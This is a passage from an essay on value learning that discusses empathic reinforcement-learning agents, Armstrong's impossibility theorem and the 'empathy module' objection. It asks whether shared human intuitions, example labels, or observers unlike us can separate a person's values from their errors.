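In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent use its own reward function, as well as its own planner, to model another agent. In their simulation, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can injure the other. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in working order. It imagines swapping places with the cat, estimates how good that position would be for itself, and gives this estimate some weight alongside its own prospects. Robots that gave the estimate more weight injured fewer cats, but they also learned more slowly and survived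 less well, because an injured cat leaves the room and the robot is then safe.

The robot can learn nothing about the cat's values from its behaviour, because the simulated cat moves at random. The designers supplied the robot's reward and decided that the cat's would be similar. This is a reasonable guess about physical injury. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that it fails elsewhere, since a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall but a cat would not be, and two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. Such a helper, if it disliked tunnels, would try to keep everyone out of them, including people who enjoyed them. As one remedy, they suggest letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it, though someone would have to tell the robot which signals to believe.

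A later system allows for different tastes. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024), in *EMOTE*, give the example of someone who loves chocolate and hates liquorice. She can understand a person enjoying liquorice by imagining that he is eating chocolate. In their system, one network redraws the other agent's surroundings until the learning agent would make the same move itself. In a game about collecting coloured pellets, for example, it tends to give the other agent's pellets the colour of the learner's own. The learner then works out how much it would value that move in the redrawn scene and takes this as the other agent's value, Q(s, a). From these values it calculates a reward:

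R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the situation that follows, a′ is any action available there, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

Senadeera and colleagues present this as a solution to the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. An agent that walks from A to B may be attracted to B or repelled by A. Their method gives a single answer because they assume that for everything either the learner or the walker values, the other values something about as much. If the designers doubled the learner's rewards, the learner would attribute rewards about twice as large to the same walker. The assumption therefore selects one of the possible reward functions without providing evidence that it is the right one.

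It can still be useful when the agents are alike. In a game where each agent could harm the other, two versions of EMOTE reduced the learner's harm rate to 0.24 and 0.17, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method and 0.50 for a selfish agent. In another game, the other agent needed a pellet from behind a locked door that only the learner could open, using a button in front of the door. EMOTE sometimes redrew the button as one of the learner's own pellets, because the other agent approached the door much as the learner approached pellets. This makes it look as if the other agent wanted the button, though it was probably heading for the pellet. Senadeera and colleagues also expect poor results when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have little in common with them. As in the two earlier systems, the learner gets its own reward from the game.

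More recent work varies in how much of the agent's self-model it uses to model others. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent models itself with four components and models the other agent with the same structure but different contents. One component conventionally represents preferences, so the designers have already separated preferences from everything else. Separate modules predict what the other agent will do from the history of the two agents' interaction, so the agent doesn't plan on the other's behalf to make that prediction.

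*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) recommends that a machine use its own thinking to simulate others when it has no evidence about them. It can then correct its model by acting on its predictions and learning from the resulting rewards or penalties. This would help if the traveller did something unexpected, but the three helpers already predict her correctly. Feedback could distinguish between the helpers if the rewards depended on how well her journeys went for her, but whoever set the rewards would already need to know what she valued.

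*Artificial Empathy* discusses a different method, which trains a language model to represent itself and others more similarly. It says this training can produce behaviour that appears aligned, but objects that the method is based mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying which internal patterns represent the self and which represent others. Its proposed alternative aims to reconstruct another agent's policy. Even if this succeeded completely, it would not solve the problem described by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because their observer already knows the policy.

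### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives self-prediction a more central role. Its theoretical agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn about others from its own actions, because agents with a shared origin, or with similar solutions to the same problem, tend to behave alike.

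The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it has a reason to cooperate. To reason this way, it has to predict what both will do, but it doesn't need to know which parts of their behaviour are errors. The framework is also for reinforcement-learning agents, which pursue a reward instead of inferring their values from their own conduct.

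Meulemans and colleagues also give some support for assuming that others are similar. They prove that an ideal reasoner that prefers simple worlds will expect a connection between its own policy and the rest of the world, including other agents. Two similar programs take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones, so worlds containing similar agents are simpler. An agent can therefore use Occam's razor as a reason to expect others to resemble it, but not to split its own policy into values and errors.

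Studying many people at once might also separate the planner from the reward function. If people share a planner but differ in their values, the shortest description of them all might state the planner once and then give each person's reward function. Like the edits to a reward table, this comparison would rule out the indifferent planner. It would also count against the greedy planner, which would need each person's reward function to contain her entire policy. An observer who studied only Maya couldn't make this comparison.

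But this method separates what people have in common from what varies between them, and the common part may include values. Almost everyone hates pain, so the shortest description would store that fact once, alongside any biases that everyone shares. An observer who took the common part to be the planner would then mistake the hatred of pain for a bias. If every traveller disliked tunnels as much as 18 minutes of travel, the observer would mistake that dislike for a bias too. The method also doesn't rule out the account with the opposite values, because reversing the shared planner and everyone's rewards together adds only a couple of symbols to the description.

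### The empathy module

People are quite good at interpreting one another, which seems to be evidence against the theorem. Armstrong raises this objection to his own result in *Is my result wrong*. He can watch someone, estimate what she wants, hear her confirm it, and use the estimate to predict what she will do. He appears to have inferred her preferences from her behaviour, which is impossible without further assumptions according to the theorem.

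His answer is that people bring the assumptions with them. He suggests that humans have an *empathy module*, E, which estimates a person's preferences, and a prediction module, P, which uses those estimates to forecast behaviour. Evolution tends to reuse what it has, so these modules are similar in everyone. Let h_K be a record of how a person K behaves in ordinary circumstances, and let ȟ_K be K's history as she knows it from the inside, including her deliberations. If H and J are two other people, then

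E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K).

Two onlookers reach similar conclusions about K, and K reaches a similar conclusion about herself. The modules E and P evolved together, so it isn't surprising that people can make good predictions from their estimates of what others want.

*Humans interpreting humans*, another of his essays, gives examples of judgments that hardly anyone would dispute. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and someone who is drunk will be worse at carrying out long-term plans. The essay turns this agreement into an explicit normative assumption that, when H and K are both human, H's model of K's preferences and rationality is evidence about what both actually are.

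Armstrong concludes that the theorem and the objection are both correct. He thinks we should generally trust our instincts about each other, while recognising that they vary somewhat. As an example, he cites a 1984 study that found Americans typically explained behaviour by the person's own characteristics, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

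Under the formula, several estimates are close to one another, but they need not be close to what K values. Three kitchen scales with the same fault will agree on a weight and all be wrong. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's study of a job applicant, participants' explanations of why they liked her agreed with outsiders' estimates but not with what had actually influenced them. The researchers could measure the real influences, but they could not have measured whether an influence was a value or an error.

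K's agreement with our account of her is a partial check on it. She has evidence we lack, so she can correct us if we assume she noticed a sign that she missed. But she interprets that evidence with a module like ours. If the module always treats some kind of bias as a preference, she will probably make the same mistake about herself.

Natural selection might have made the module accurate, depending on what the module was selected for. If people had benefited only from predicting one another, selection would not have favoured one split between values and errors over another that made the same predictions. But people also benefited from helping their relatives, and the choice of split affected how well they did that. A parent who thought that crying babies were enjoying themselves would have raised fewer children. This is some reason to think the module is right about basic feelings, at least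 when people want what keeps them alive, but much less reason to trust it about whether a traveller dislikes tunnels or overestimates their risks.

If preferences are only an interpretation, as Armstrong believes, then agreement between modules isn't evidence of a further fact about preferences, though it does determine which interpretation people will accept. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact needs a separate reason, like the one about crying babies, to believe that the shared module identifies it correctly.

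Researchers who use human judgement to test a program face the same question. To check whether their program's conclusions were plausible, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain similar behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people saw a walker who had previously gone to the vegetarian café. Some then saw her stop at a doughnut shop on the way there, and they rated highest the explanation that she had given in to temptation. Others saw her take a longer route that avoided the shop, and they rated highest the explanation that she was avoiding temptation. The program also uses temptation in its explanation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming people are good at such judgements in simple, familiar settings. That seems fair, but the experiment measures how closely the program matches the human module, not whether the module is right.

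### Learning what wanting is from examples

Perhaps an observer could do without an empathy module. A trainee mechanic learns what "running rough" means from examples a colleague points out, presumably without needing a special faculty. Similarly, we could show an alien many scenes of people, with labels such as "wants to go for a walk" or "wants to be accepted", and let it work out what the scenes with each label have in common. Eventually it might form a general concept of wanting. It would have to group things roughly as we do, but it wouldn't need to share our desires or biases, and the more labels it had, the less its own habits of thought would matter.

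This is a good reply to the view that only a creature like us could interpret us, and it removes the need to assume that the other person has the same planner as the observer. But the labels now replace that assumption, because whoever labels a scene "wants to be accepted" has used her own empathy module to choose that label.

*Is my result wrong* makes this point about a program for detecting clickbait. The programmers collect examples, train a neural network on them, and adjust it until the results look reasonable. Clickbait is something that people are likely to click on but don't really want to read, so every example contains a judgement about which clicks are mistakes. The programmers are therefore putting their own judgements into the system, though the work may feel like debugging. Armstrong doesn't object, as long as they realise this and check whether other people would judge differently.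 He expects such systems to do badly in unfamiliar situations, because the human modules that supplied the labels are reliable only in typical ones.

Someone labelling travellers would have to decide whether to label the rule 38 + 40q < t "dislikes tunnels" or "overestimates risks". If she relied on clues such as a tense face, a program trained on her labels could learn to use the same clues and sort new travellers as she would, but it would also learn any mistakes in how she used them. People wouldn't agree on a label for Maya. Examples help most in cases where people already agree, but an agent trying to understand itself most needs help with the disputed cases.

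A reader of *Is my result wrong* proposes a rough definition instead of labels. He compares values to the files on a computer. Someone could simulate every particle in the machine without mentioning files. He says that changing a few words in the argument against inferring human values would "prove" that computers don't have files. We can still define files well enough as what appears when someone opens the file viewer. Similarly, we could define a person's values as something her actual actions serve better than most other actions would.

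This is a sensible assumption, and it rules out the possibility that the traveller always chooses what she likes least. But it doesn't rule out either split A or split B. On split B, she makes a mistake only when t is more than 20 + 40q but no more than 38 + 40q. If most of her journeys fall outside that range, most of her choices serve her wish to save time, so split B fits the definition too.

### Minds unlike ours

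The instincts we use to judge what others want also lead us to see wants in things that have none. People describe storms as angry and stock markets as nervous, and sometimes half believe it. We could try to be more sceptical of these impressions, but if we were as sceptical about people, we would miss feelings they really have.

*Is my result wrong* predicts that our empathy will start to fail with people who have altered their own minds, with AIs, and with mergers of the two. Armstrong suggests the aliens in *Star Trek* are easier for us to understand than the people of seventh-century China, because the aliens are modern humans with a few exaggerated traits. But he thinks both are typical compared with the full range of possible minds.

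An observer from elsewhere in that range would have the same trouble interpreting us. A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* points out that one person's anger at another is obvious to both of them, but an outsider might not know whether it was a passing tantrum, a commitment to kill, a joke or a piece of theatre.

Suppose an alien comes from a species that speaks sincerely only in public and under strong emotion, and treats calm private conversation as a courtesy. It understands itself perfectly, so it can misread others only by wrongly assuming they are like it. It notices that employees praise their boss in meetings, mock him in private, and then do what he asks. It reasonably concludes that the praise is sincere, because the praise matches what they do. If an employee takes the alien aside and calmly explains its mistake, it will politely agree without changing its mind, because it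 doesn't think calm private remarks are meant to be believed. An emotional speech in public might not work either, because other people will be saying different things just as passionately, and a speech planned in private may sound false.

More observation might not help the alien. It could become better than any human at predicting what people do and say, and still misjudge which remarks are sincere. To correct it, someone would have to get it to accept at least a few human statements as true descriptions of what people want.

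An observer with no empathy module might make a different mistake and assume that everyone is fully rational. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that this would be the simpler assumption for most non-human observers. "She wanted to go to the café but gave in to temptation" seems a simple explanation to us because we already have the machinery for understanding it. A helper that assumed full rationality would never see a reason to intervene, even if the traveller was on her detour because she had misread the sign.
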